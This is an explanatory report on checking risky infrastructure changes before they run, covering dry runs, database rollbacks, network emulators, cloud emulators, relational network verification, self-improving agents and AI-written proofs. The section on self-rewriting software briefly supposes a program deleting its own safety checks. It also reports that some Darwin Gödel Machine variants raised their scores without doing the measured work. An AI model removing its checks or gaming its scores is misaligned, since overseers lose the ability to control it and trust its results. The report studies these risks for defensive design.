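Rules that check a plan test no more of the real path than the plan does, and they cannot evaluate a value that is still unknown. HashiCorp released its newer rule system, tfpolicy, as a public beta in July (InfoQ, *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework*, 2026). It can also check rules after deployment, and HashiCorp's *Introducing tfpolicy* explains that some violations only become visible then. A check at that stage can report a harmful change but not prevent it, so a gate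 should refuse a plan if an important value is unknown.

A reply to ooh in *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?* lists three ways to protect a database, in order of preference. The first is to use credentials that cannot delete databases, because AWS itself then enforces the limit. Rules on the saved plan come second, since someone could run Terraform without them. The prevent_destroy setting comes last because it is easy to remove by accident.

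### Dry runs in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines, offers both local and server-side dry runs. Its users send descriptions of what should run to a central API server. A local dry run checks the description without contacting this server, so it misses any rule that only the server enforces. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes the server-side version, in which the server handles the request as usual but does not store the result. The server fills in default values, applies the organisation's own rules and returns the finished object. The kubectl diff command shows how that object differs from the live one.

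Some of those rules run in separate programs that could have side effects, such as writing to another database. Kubernetes therefore rejects a dry run unless every such program involved is declared to have no side effects in this mode. If a declaration is wrong, the dry run could still cause real changes. Kubernetes' built-in checks also needed attention. According to *KEP-576*, the design proposal for the feature, the quota check normally reduces the remaining allowance as it handles each request, which a dry run must not do.

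The dry run skips everything that happens after the server stores the object. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide for a Kubernetes add-on, notes that Kubernetes starts no software and contacts no external systems during the dry run. A request to run a program with a misspelled name can therefore pass the dry run and fail only when a machine tries to download the program.

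A server-side dry run needs the same permissions as the real change. An agent that can preview a deletion this way can also carry it out, so the gate should hold the credentials and run the preview for the agent.

### Trying a database change and undoing it

Databases allow a more realistic test, because a team can run the change inside a transaction, a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. The team can look at the result and then cancel everything with the command ROLLBACK. *Need concrete "Why Postgres not MySQL"* (Chris, 2003) describes this as normal practice for installing new features in a live PostgreSQL database. The database makes the change before undoing it, so this is not strictly a dry run.

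The advantage is that the change runs against real data, which can expose errors that a preview could not find by only reading the script. Danjou's *Why you should care that your SQL DDL is transactional* gives the example of a table of ingredients in which one column holds the name, quantity and unit together. A script adds separate columns and splits the text between them. Adding the columns works, but the split fails because the database finds an empty string where it expects a number. Danjou then rolls back the transaction, which returns the table to its original state.

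The trial uses the real database engine and data, and it tests most of the database's constraints. It skips the final commit, so it does not test any constraints that PostgreSQL has been set to check only then. It also cannot show whether the application works with the new columns, because other users never see them.

A trial run on a live system can itself cause an outage. AWS's *DDL and distributed transactions in Aurora DSQL* notes that some changes in standard PostgreSQL, such as building an index, lock the table while they run. If the build takes four minutes and a shop receives 30 orders a minute, 120 orders will wait or fail, even though the team planned to undo the change. Large trials should therefore be run on a copy of the system.

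A COMMIT command in an agent's script would end the trial early and make all changes up to that point permanent, so the ROLLBACK at the end could not undo them. The gate should reject any script that contains a COMMIT command.

Support also varies between databases. In PostgreSQL, a rollback can undo almost any change to the structure of the data, but the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* lists creating and deleting whole databases as exceptions. Aurora DSQL, an AWS database that resembles PostgreSQL, allows only one structural change per transaction and doesn't allow data changes in the same transaction, so Danjou's script could not run there as a single trial. MySQL 8 is the most dangerous of the three because, as Bytebase's *Postgres vs. MySQL* explains, it commits automatically when it reaches a structural change. A trial that deletes a table there deletes it permanently.

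## Testing a change on a copy of the system

A team can carry a change through to the end on a copy of the system, including the steps that a dry run skips, and watch what happens afterwards. A single database is easy to copy by restoring last night's backup on a separate server. Running the script there shows how long an index takes to build, but not whether the company's website still works afterwards, because the website is not in the copy. The value of the copy depends mostly on how much of the surrounding system the team decides to include.

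Deciding how much of the system to copy is hardest in computer networks. Switches and routers direct traffic using information from neighbouring devices, so a mistake on one device can cut off a data centre on another continent. Testing a copy of that device alone would not reveal the problem.

### Microsoft's CrystalNet

*CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes an emulator of Microsoft's cloud network. The emulator runs the same software and production configurations as the real devices, but in containers and virtual machines, isolated environments that let one server emulate many devices. It can start thousands of emulated devices within minutes. Engineers operate them with the same tools they use on the real network, so a rehearsal also tests the tools.

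Microsoft used CrystalNet to rehearse replacing its regional backbones, the networks that connect data centres in the same region. Microsoft reports that its engineers found several obscure bugs in their tools and scripts during the rehearsals. The migrations then caused no incidents, although customer traffic kept flowing throughout. The engineers also made no typing errors, which they attributed to practice. Microsoft does not compare these migrations with similar unrehearsed ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But checking only the new configuration would not have exposed the bugs in the scripts, because it would not have run them.

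### How much of the network to include

An emulated device needs between 1 and 16 gigabytes of memory, so a full copy of a very large network is expensive. CrystalNet reduces the cost by copying only the devices inside a boundary. It starts with the devices that the change affects and adds others until, according to its rule, the copy will behave like the full network. If the rule leaves out a device that matters, the change can work in the copy and still cause an outage in the real network.

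*Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) compares this rule with the incident history of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance had on the order of 100 network incidents in three years, and changes caused about a third of them. Most of the others came from problems such as traffic surges and failed devices, which rehearsing changes would not have prevented. Of the change-caused incidents, 30% involved often undocumented behaviour specific to one manufacturer's devices, and over 90% arose on core devices, which connect data centres to each other and to outside networks. These percentages are based on only a few dozen incidents.

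CrystalNet's rule could have missed about 60% of ByteDance's change-caused incidents. The rule assumes that devices rarely remove or rewrite the record of a route's path, but ByteDance's core devices often do, and this caused 15% of the incidents. The rule also expands the copy mainly upwards, towards the core, which is not enough for the 55% of incidents that involved more than one data centre. The total is 60% because 10% of incidents had both problems. Gao and colleagues were presenting a rival design, and their figure describes only ByteDance's network. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the boundary relies on assumptions about Microsoft's own routing, so the rule may work well at Microsoft.

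One of the incidents that the rule could have missed began with a change to a route. Routers tell each other about routes using a protocol called BGP. Every network has a number, and each route carries a list of the networks it has passed through. Routers generally prefer routes with shorter lists, so an engineer can make a route less attractive by adding a number. The list also prevents loops, because a router can drop a route that already contains its own network's number. The incident unfolded as follows:

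1. A configuration change made a device in ByteDance's global network add a number to the list for a route to a data centre. The number was the global network's own.
2. The device sent the route to a route reflector, which distributes routes to the rest of the global network.
3. The reflector's software did not treat the repeated number as a loop, so it passed the route on. Some manufacturers check for loops only in routes that arrive from other networks, and this one came from inside.
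4. Another manufacturer had made the remaining devices in the global network, and their software checked inside routes too. They found their own network's number on the list and dropped the route.

To reproduce this fault, a copy must include at least the changed device, the reflector and one of the devices that dropped the route, each running its own manufacturer's software. To detect the fault by testing whether one data centre can reach another, the copy must also include both data centres. The data centres sit below the global network, so a rule that expands upwards leaves them out.

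In another incident, an operator took traffic off a switch by disabling a group of connections, then enabled the group again, which appeared to undo the change. On this manufacturer's switch, disabling the group also deleted the configuration lines that assigned each connection to it, and enabling it did not restore them. One connection lost a rule that had made its path look longer, so all the traffic moved to that connection and congested it. A preview that listed only the operator's commands would have missed the problem, because the two commands appear to cancel out.

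### How Crescent works

ByteDance's emulator, Crescent, keeps a copy running that includes every core device and a sample of the others, so it doesn't need a new boundary for each change. The copy contains less than 2% of the company's devices and needs four servers. A full copy would need more than 200 if the number of servers grew in proportion to the number of devices.

Core devices deserve this priority. If half of ByteDance's changes affected core devices and caused 90% of the change-related incidents, a change to a core device would be nine times as likely to cause an incident as a change elsewhere. Somewhat more than half of the changes actually affect core devices, so the ratio would be smaller.

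Sampling the other devices works because ByteDance generates their configurations from templates, so devices on the same level behave alike. In one example, a change affects eight switches from two manufacturers. Crescent emulates one switch from each manufacturer and seven devices that connect them to the core, nine devices in total instead of 32. A switch configured by hand could behave differently from the sample, so ByteDance regularly checks its devices for departures from the design rules.

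To test a change, Crescent does the following:

1. It fetches the current configuration of any affected devices that are not already in the copy.
2. It adapts the configuration to the emulated devices. For example, it renames ports, lowers the maximum packet size and removes some security commands that would stop the emulated links from working.
3. It starts the devices and connects them to the running copy. This takes about two minutes, compared with about an hour to build a new copy.
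4. It carries out the planned change one command at a time. After each command it waits for the routes to settle, then looks for configuration errors, unexpected route changes, failed connections and loops. These checks take about a minute.

The second step sacrifices some fidelity, because the copy cannot reveal a mistake in a command that Crescent has removed.

ByteDance refreshes the copy every day. Suppose 5% of the devices change each day, independently of each other, and a test depends on 20 of them. By the end of the day, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is out of date. Refreshing the whole copy takes about three and a half minutes on average, so a team could do it just before an important test.

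Engineers can also cause failures in the copy to find bad changes that do no harm until something else fails. When ByteDance simulated failed links and devices, it found a device at the network's edge that lacked an important setting. The network worked normally, but traffic could have looped if particular links had failed.

ByteDance's incidents per thousand changes fell steadily after the company introduced Crescent in late 2020, and fell further after it made Crescent mandatory for critical changes in mid-2022. This is encouraging, but ByteDance had no comparison group, and other improvements over those years may explain part of the decline.

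### What Crescent missed

Crescent copies the devices' software and configuration, but not the traffic or the hardware. Some incidents still occurred because traffic spread unevenly across links, and the copy cannot adequately reproduce congestion or delays. But it can sometimes reveal the cause of congestion. In the incident with the re-enabled connections, comparing the routes before and after would have shown that traffic had only one path left.

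Crescent also cannot catch hardware faults, such as a failing device or a link that keeps going up and down. CrystalNet can include real devices in its emulated network, which helps a team test a particular device model but does not reproduce a fault in one unit in production. Crescent also missed incidents that started in management software, such as a faulty program that sends configurations to devices. An organisation that lets an agent change its network should therefore send the agent's commands through the same management software in the rehearsal as in production.

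Emulated devices can also have problems that real ones don't. When one manufacturer's software was emulated with many ports, the process that discovers neighbouring devices kept crashing, although routing still worked. Nobody noticed until the crash logs had used up the server's memory.

### When the copy reached production

Crescent once caused an incident itself. The emulated devices had production configurations, so they were set to send their log messages to a central collector. Docker, the software that ran the containers, had automatically given each one a default route, a path for traffic to any address without a more specific route. The log messages therefore reached the production collector, which could not distinguish them from those of real devices. The messages listed many failed links, and operators spent a lot of effort finding out why.

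To fix this, the team now removes the default route and deletes the logging settings when it adapts each configuration. Either measure would have stopped these messages. Removing the route also blocks traffic that nobody thought of, while deleting the settings still works if someone later restores the route to download an update.

A more faithful copy can be harder to isolate because it contains production's addresses, passwords and scheduled jobs, all of which will work if the copy can reach production. A complete copy of an online shop, for example, might charge customers again for yesterday's orders. The team should block the copy's connections to production before loading any configuration, replace the passwords with ones that work only in the copy, and then confirm from inside the copy that it cannot reach production.

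### Measuring the fidelity of cloud emulators

When Gao and colleagues described Crescent, they had not yet measured how closely it matches production. They planned to compare the forwarding rules in the two networks, but production's rules change constantly, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Emulators of cloud services are easier to check because a tester can send the same request to the emulator and the real service.

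In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (2025), Mazhar, Alam and colleagues compared two emulators with the real cloud services. Azurite is Microsoft's official emulator of its Azure storage services, and LocalStack is another company's emulator of AWS. The researchers covered 255 operations, such as creating a storage container or deleting a table, across five services. Their program generated sequences of requests with varied values, sent each sequence to the emulator and the real service, and compared the responses, error messages and important parts of the stored data. They then reproduced each difference and traced its cause in the emulator's code.

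They found differences in 94 of the 255 operations, or 37%. This does not mean that 37% of requests go wrong, because many differences appear only with particular values. The emulators' developers had listed 37 of the 94 operations as fully supported. The differences had three kinds of consequence:

| Consequence | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code passes on the emulator but fails on the real service | 35 | Azurite creates a file from an invalid web address, and Azure rejects the request |
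| Code fails on the emulator but works on the real service | 45 | LocalStack rejects a valid storage setting because it misapplies a rule about regions |
| Both reject the request, but the emulator's error is misleading | 18 | LocalStack reports an internal error when the request named an invalid file |

An emulator that accepts requests the real system would reject lowers a test's catch rate, and one that rejects requests the real system would accept raises its false alarm rate. The emulators studied often accepted requests that lacked the necessary authorisation. This matters especially for agents, because a team cannot rely on such an emulator to show that an agent's permissions are narrow enough.

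Seven differences did not show up in the responses. For example, when asked to restore a deleted container, both Azure and the emulator Azurite reported success, but Azure restored the container with its contents and Azurite created an empty one. A team that rehearses a recovery on an emulator therefore has to check the data as well as the response.

Timing caused some of the most serious differences. Azure deletes a container in the background, so a program that deletes one and immediately creates another with the same name gets an error. Azurite deletes the container at once, so the same program works.

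To see how much this matters in practice, Mazhar and colleagues ran the existing tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the real services. In five of the projects, 100 tests gave different results. Of these, 96 passed on the emulator and failed on the real service, and four did the opposite. The imbalance is probably because most of the projects routinely test on emulators, so their developers would already have fixed or removed tests that fail there. One project, DurableTask, accounted for 79 of the 100 tests, largely because it uses a few of the affected operations very often.

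Running these tests on the real service can be inexpensive. One project's tests made over 120,000 requests to Azure, and running them 500 times cost $74.50, or about 15 cents a run. Tests that start large servers would cost more. Mazhar and colleagues built a tool that runs tests on the emulator and repeats only the doubtful ones on the real service. The tool avoided every real request for one project but none for DurableTask.

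Gaps in an emulator can also distort measurements of AI models. *IaC Generation with LLMs* used LocalStack in place of AWS to judge infrastructure code written by language models. This made the results easier to repeat, but a model could get credit for code that AWS would reject.

### Generating emulators with language models

Many operations are missing from emulators altogether. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that Moto, the software behind LocalStack, could emulate 236 of the 731 operations in four AWS services, or about 32%. Coverage was 68% for a popular database service but 11% for a firewall service, where Moto could create a firewall but not delete one, so an agent could not rehearse a cleanup script there.

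Moto also allowed a program to delete a network that still contained an internet gateway, which AWS does not allow. A Terraform plan does not catch this kind of error either, so a change could pass both the dry run and the emulator and then fail in production.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having a language model write the emulator from the provider's documentation. The model does not write ordinary code. It describes each resource as a state machine, which lists the resource's possible states and the requests that change them. A public internet address, for example, has a region and may have a network card attached. The rules might be:

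- Creating the address records its region.
- Attaching a network card succeeds only if the card is in the same region.
- Deleting the address succeeds only if no card is attached.

A program written once by engineers runs these descriptions. The narrow format makes some errors easy to detect automatically, such as a request that should only read data but also changes it. To find other errors, the system generates sequences of requests that test each rule, sends them to both the emulator and the real cloud, and asks the model to correct any differences.

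An early version covered all 45 firewall operations. In a comparison with AWS, it responded correctly to 11 of 12 test sequences, compared with three for an emulator that the same model wrote directly as code. This suggests that the format helps, but 12 sequences are too few to show that the emulator is accurate across hundreds of operations. The correction step also focuses on common requests, so errors may remain in rare requests that a high-risk change may depend on.

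Alchemy's *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (2026) describes building emulators by starting with the real cloud instead of the documentation. The company's AI agents write tests and run them on real services, and the same tests then make it possible to build an emulator.

A language model can also stand in for a service, making up responses as requests arrive. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that two earlier systems of this kind were checked only on whether their responses seemed plausible. Plausibility is a poor standard for a sandbox, because Azurite's empty container was also a plausible result. *MIRAGE* bases its responses on the service's source code or recorded traffic, and compares them with the real service's values.

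### Aether, a digital twin operated by agents

Crescent's engineers write the plan for each change. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents decide what to test as well as running the tests. The system comes from the network equipment maker Cisco and the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom. Its digital twin is a database of the network's devices, connections and settings. Five agents, all using the older model GPT-4o, divide the work: one talks to the user, one looks up facts about the network, one assesses the change's likely impact, one plans tests and one runs them. A person or another program writes the change, and a person makes the final decision.

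In the twin, Aether applies the proposed change to a snapshot of production and compares the network before and after, an idea it takes from relational verification. If production changes in a way that conflicts with the proposal, Aether updates the snapshot and repeats the affected tests.

Auge and colleagues tested Aether on eight invented scenarios, each with a correct change and a faulty one. Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes, in under four minutes on average. Of all the changes it blocked, 64% were faulty (its precision). Because there were equal numbers of correct and faulty changes, it must also have blocked about 53% of the correct ones (0.94 × 0.36 ÷ 0.64).

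Aether's precision would be much lower in production, where most changes are harmless. If 1% of changes were faulty, it would block about nine faulty changes and 520 correct ones in every thousand, a precision of under 2%. That would be too many blocked changes for routine work, but Aether could still be worth using for very risky changes. With the costs in the earlier database example, it would prevent an expected loss of $4,700 per change and cost about $1,100, nearly all of it from false alarms.

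Most of the false alarms came from tests of side issues, often because the twin lacked the necessary data. When Auge and colleagues counted only the test for the main fault, precision rose to 89%. Removing tests for which the twin lacks the data would therefore be a sensible first improvement.

The paper's headline figure of 100% detection comes from a separate test on two past incidents at an internet provider. The researchers recreated the incidents on a laboratory network of 25 routers. Aether rejected the faulty change in every run, which took six to seven minutes. Precision was 57% for one incident and 90% for the other.

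One of these incidents shows why it helps to design tests around the purpose of a change. Engineers had moved a summary route, which covers a whole group of addresses, to a new router that lacked the individual routes behind it. The core routers sent half of the traffic to the new router, which dropped it. A general connectivity test would still have succeeded half the time. Aether's agents instead planned tests for the specific routes that should and should not exist after the move, though in 11% of runs they left out the tests for routes that should not exist.

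Aether's twin relies on models and simulations of devices and does not yet run the manufacturers' own software, although this is planned. The twin may therefore miss the kind of undocumented behaviour that caused 30% of ByteDance's change-related incidents.

### A checklist for judging a copy

A copy without realistic traffic is fine for testing a new permission, but not for finding out whether a smaller server can handle the load. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends that, before collecting any data, the team choose what to measure, how much error to accept in each measurement, and which test runs will count as failed. The team then runs the same script on the copy and the real system at the same time and compares the results. If a delay averages 20 milliseconds in production, for example, the team might accept anything from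 18 to 22 in the copy.

| Property | Question | Practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the copy include everything that could react to the change? | Recreate past incidents and see whether the copy reproduces them |
| State | Are its data and settings like production's, including old or faulty records? | Compare versions, settings and record counts with production |
| Load | Could the change fail only under heavy use? | Replay recorded traffic at its busiest level |
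| Timing | Do background tasks take as long as they do in production? | Delete something large and immediately recreate it |
| Outside dependencies | Which real services has an emulator replaced? | Send the planned requests to the real service in a test account |
| Isolation | Can anything in the copy reach production? | Try to connect to production from inside the copy |
| Age | What has changed in production since the last refresh? | Refresh the copy just before the test |

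Recreating past incidents also gives a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the copy reproduces 16 of 20 incidents, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. The true rate for new faults is probably lower, because the team may have built the copy with those incidents in mind. The team should set some incidents aside while building the copy and use them only for this test.

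## Proving properties of a change before it runs

A proof can cover runs that the team never tried when it rehearsed the change on a copy. Suppose an agent edits a firewall that accepts or rejects each connection by its 32-bit source address and 16-bit port number. There are 2^48 combinations, or about 281 trillion, so testing a million of them every second would take almost nine years. A proof can handle them in groups. If the firewall has two rules, "accept everything on port 443" and "reject everything else", two cases cover all 281 trillion combinations, because every connection falls under one rule or the other.

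Most software has too many cases to test one by one. In *Formal CHERI* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2022), researchers who proved security properties of a processor design note that testing reaches only a tiny fraction of a program's possible paths, and exploitable bugs can remain in the rest.

### What a proof guarantees

A proof applies to a model, which is a precise description of the system. It guarantees that the property holds in every case, provided that the model matches the system and the specification captures what people want. A separate program usually checks each step of the proof, so any mistake must be in the model, the specification or the checking program itself.

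A model can go wrong by leaving out part of the system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that fed random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The test found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program goes past the end of its allotted memory. The error was in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The proof had not covered the runtime, which is the software that Lean programs depend on when they run.

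The people who write a proof may not know whether it matches the running code. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its partners, lets a customer check which language model produced a reply. It exists as a paper, a formal protocol and a working program. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not guarantee that the three agree, so someone has to check the formal statements by hand.

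A second proof can narrow this gap. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, first proved a property of a model of its balance checks, and later proved that the real C++ function is equivalent to the model. The early work also exposed a bug in the design before the company had started writing the code.

A specification is wrong if a harmful change can satisfy it. After an incident like the one at PocketOS, a team might prove that its agent can never delete a volume attached to a production service. The proof would be correct, but the agent could still delete an unattached volume that holds the only backup.

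### Four attempts to reroute one flow of traffic

Engineers at a large cloud provider needed four attempts over three weeks to reroute a single flow of traffic. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use the case in *Relational Network Verification* to explain why network changes are hard to verify. The traffic was going from region A to region D through region B. The engineers wanted it to avoid B and all other traffic to stay as it was.

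T1 passed through five groups of routers, A1-B1-B2-B3-D1. The new path was to be A1-A2-A3-D1.

1. **The traffic did not move.** The engineers allowed T1's addresses on the A2 routers and expected A1 to choose the shorter path. However, the routers in region B advertised these addresses with a high "local preference", a setting that outranks path length. The engineers responsible for region A did not know this.
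2. **Other traffic moved too.** The engineers raised the preference at A2 and lowered it in region B. T1 left its old path, but a typing error at B2 also diverted other traffic, T2.
3. **T1 took a detour.** The engineers corrected the typing error, which fixed T2. They then saw that T1 was going from A3 back into region B, because an old configuration error made that route look cheaper than the direct link. The second attempt had the same fault, but they had overlooked it.
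4. **The change worked.**

The engineers found these faults by reading lists of path changes. A simulator calculated the path of each recent flow before and after the change, and another step grouped flows whose paths changed in the same way. The list for the second attempt had 46 groups. Other changes produce more than 10,000, and an experienced engineer can check only tens of groups a day. At 50 a day, 10,000 groups would take 200 working days, so engineers sometimes check only a sample.

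The provider already had a verification tool, but it examined only the network as it would be after the change. It checked rules that should always hold, such as "never block DNS traffic" (DNS translates website names into addresses). These rules were too broad to catch the faults in T1 and T2, which only sent traffic along the wrong path.

A rule stating T1's exact new path would have caught the first fault and the detour, but not the change to T2, because the "after" state doesn't record where T2 went before. To protect T2 and everything else, the engineers would have had to write down the correct path for about a million classes of traffic, many of which other teams managed.

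### Relational verification

Relational verification compares the system before and after a change. The engineer states what should change, and the specification requires everything else to stay the same. Xu and colleagues built a tool called Rela that does this for networks. In words, the specification for T1 is:

- Traffic that goes from A1 to D1 must take the path A1-A2-A3-D1.
- The parts of its journey before A1 and after D1 must stay the same.
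- All other traffic must keep its old path.

In Rela's language this takes about 10 lines, although the change moved more than 100,000 flows. The last rule protects T2 without mentioning it, so the engineer does not need to know that T2 exists.

Rela treats each path as a string of router names, so the old and new networks become two sets of strings. For traffic that should stay the same, it checks that

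Old ∩ Z = New ∩ Z

where Z is the set of paths that the rule covers. For traffic that should move, Rela first replaces each old path in Z with the symbol #. It replaces a new path with # only if that path follows the permitted route. If all the traffic has moved correctly, both sets contain only #. In the second attempt, T1's old path becomes #, but its new path includes the detour and stays as it is. The sets differ, so Rela rejects the change and reports the paths responsible:

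| Traffic | Old path | Path after the second attempt | Broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A1-B1-B2-B3-D1 | A1-A2-A3-B3-D1 | Must take A1-A2-A3-D1 |
| T2 | C1-B1-B2-B3-D1 | C1-C2-D1 | Must keep its old path |

Rela can compare the sets without listing every path. One flow in this network could take 100 million different paths because many parallel links connected the routers. Rela stored these paths as a graph with 38 points and about 50,000 connections, and standard algorithms can compare such graphs.

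When Xu and colleagues replayed the attempts, Rela found both faults in the second attempt at once, so the third would have been unnecessary. It also raised false alarms in the first attempt, reporting 17 groups of changed paths that the engineers had already judged harmless. The researchers added a rule to permit them. Such exceptions save work on later attempts, but each one weakens the specification, because a harmful change might produce the same difference.

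Writing the rules also forces engineers to decide what they mean. "Move the traffic to the new path" could mean that the traffic must use every possible route through the new router groups, or that any one route will do. Rela has a separate command for each meaning.

The same approach works outside networks. For a permission change, a team could require that the named employee gains access to one folder and that everyone else's access stays the same. A program can check this by comparing the current list of permissions with the list the change would produce.

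### Rela's results and limits

Xu and colleagues tried Rela on the high-risk, complex changes that the provider's technical committee reviewed between June 2023 and January 2024. There were a few dozen at most (the paper says only "10s"), on a network of over 1,000 routers. For 93% of the changes, the specification needed fewer than 10 terms. Half needed only one term, which required all traffic to keep its path. For example, an engineer might replace many detailed routes with one summary route and expect no traffic to move.

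The simulator took 140 minutes to calculate the paths before Rela could start. Rela then checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes, and the slowest took 150 minutes. Most changes would therefore take between two and three hours to simulate and check, which is acceptable for a planned migration but too slow during an outage. Production could also drift from the simulated state in that time.

These results show that the specifications are short and the checks are practical, but they do not measure how often Rela catches faults or raises false alarms. The researchers no longer had the network's state at the time of each change, so they ran all the specifications on one recent snapshot. The evidence that Rela catches real faults comes mainly from the replay of T1, where the researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

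Several kinds of failure are outside the model:

- **Load.** Rela checks which paths traffic takes, but not whether the links can carry it. It also cannot limit the number of paths a flow uses, which matters because some routers have a maximum.
- **Stateful forwarding.** Some devices treat a packet differently depending on earlier packets. For example, a firewall may admit a reply only if it saw the request. Rela assumes that devices do not do this.
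- **Traffic that nobody recorded.** The provider's process uses flows from the past hour, so it could miss a backup job that runs once a month.
- **Steps in between.** Rela compares the start and the end, so it cannot detect a loop that lasts for a minute halfway through the change.
- **Errors in the simulator.** Rela takes the simulator's paths as correct. An emulator that runs the manufacturers' own software, such as Crescent, is more likely to reproduce undocumented behaviour.

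A team making a very risky network change could therefore use Rela to check all the recorded traffic and an emulator to check each step on realistic devices.

### Software that rewrites itself

Network engineers can specify the path they want. It is much harder to specify an improvement when a program edits its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict gate for such edits in *Gödel Machines*, first published in 2003. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that works as follows:

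1. It starts with axioms, which are statements it treats as true, about its hardware, its own code and its environment. It also has a utility function, a formula that scores how well it is doing.
2. Part of the program searches for possible rewrites and for proofs that they are useful.
3. When it finds a proof that making a particular rewrite would score higher than continuing to search, it makes the rewrite.

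Schmidhuber calls each accepted rewrite "globally optimal" because the proof must also show that waiting for a better one would not be more useful. But this guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function, just as other proofs depend on a model and a specification. If the utility function rewarded only speed, the machine might prove that it should delete its safety checks. The summary of the idea in *2006* (2007) even allows for rewrites that destroy the program's proof search, so an accepted rewrite could remove the check that approved it.

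Nobody can write such a proof for most changes to a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help with one language model and confuse another, and there is no formal theory from which to work this out beforehand. Their system therefore replaces the proof with tests. It starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

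1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, chooses a new feature and adds it to its own code. The language model inside the agent does not change.
3. The new agent attempts coding tasks in a sandbox with a time limit. It starts with 10 tasks, and more promising agents get more.
4. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

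A new version does not need a higher score to enter the archive, because a change that does badly at first may be useful later. The agent that eventually did best had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. Keeping lower-scoring versions makes sense for research in a sandbox, but a gate to production should compare the new version with the one it would replace.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agent also did better with a different model. When the researchers ran both agents with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

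The Polyglot result also shows why the final test should use new tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of a 50-task sample during the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. When a team tests many variants on a small sample and picks the one with the highest score, that score probably reflects luck as well as ability. With 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 38% runs from about 25% to 52%, which is too wide to distinguish between two similar agents.

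A high score is weak evidence of anything the tasks do not measure. In related experiments, some variants raised their scores without doing the work that the scores were meant to measure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also warn that repeated rewriting could amplify a fault in safety or reliability if the benchmark does not test for it.

| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a rewrite | A proof that it increases utility | Scores on coding tasks |
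| Cases covered | All cases that the axioms describe | The tasks that the agent attempted |
| Main weakness | Nobody can write the axioms and proofs for a realistic system | The agent may behave differently on other tasks |
| Harm that the goal or score omits | Not detected | Not detected |

Later systems still use tests. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on whole lineages of agents.

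A team can test whether a rewrite makes the agent better and use a simpler formal check to show that the rewrite stays within fixed limits. For example, a program can check that the edit leaves the test files, the agent's permissions and the sandbox settings unchanged. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot modify the code that manages the archive and picks the next agent. The paper also suggests adding a part that the agent cannot change and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

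### How AI has made proofs cheaper

Until recently, few teams had the resources to prove anything about ordinary software. The best-known example, the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company.

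The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into general statements and tried to prove them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests. Each proof shows that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

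Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. No one has to read them, because a separate program, Rocq, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this checking makes language models especially well suited to writing proofs. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

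Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed some of the bugs and then proved the statement for the corrected code.

The proofs apply to the compiled program, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, and they cover only programs that do one thing at a time. A company that runs the same library on a different processor, inside a server that handles many requests at once, cannot assume the guarantee still holds.

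### Why the specification is still hard to write

"The program must not crash" is an unusually easy specification, because it suits almost any program and the fuzz tests already showed where to apply it. It also omits most of what users want. A decompression library that ignored its input and returned an empty file would never crash, so it would pass unless the test also checked the file's contents.

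A second Anthropic project measured how much it helps to know the right rule. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule about what it is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for the two best methods:

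| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

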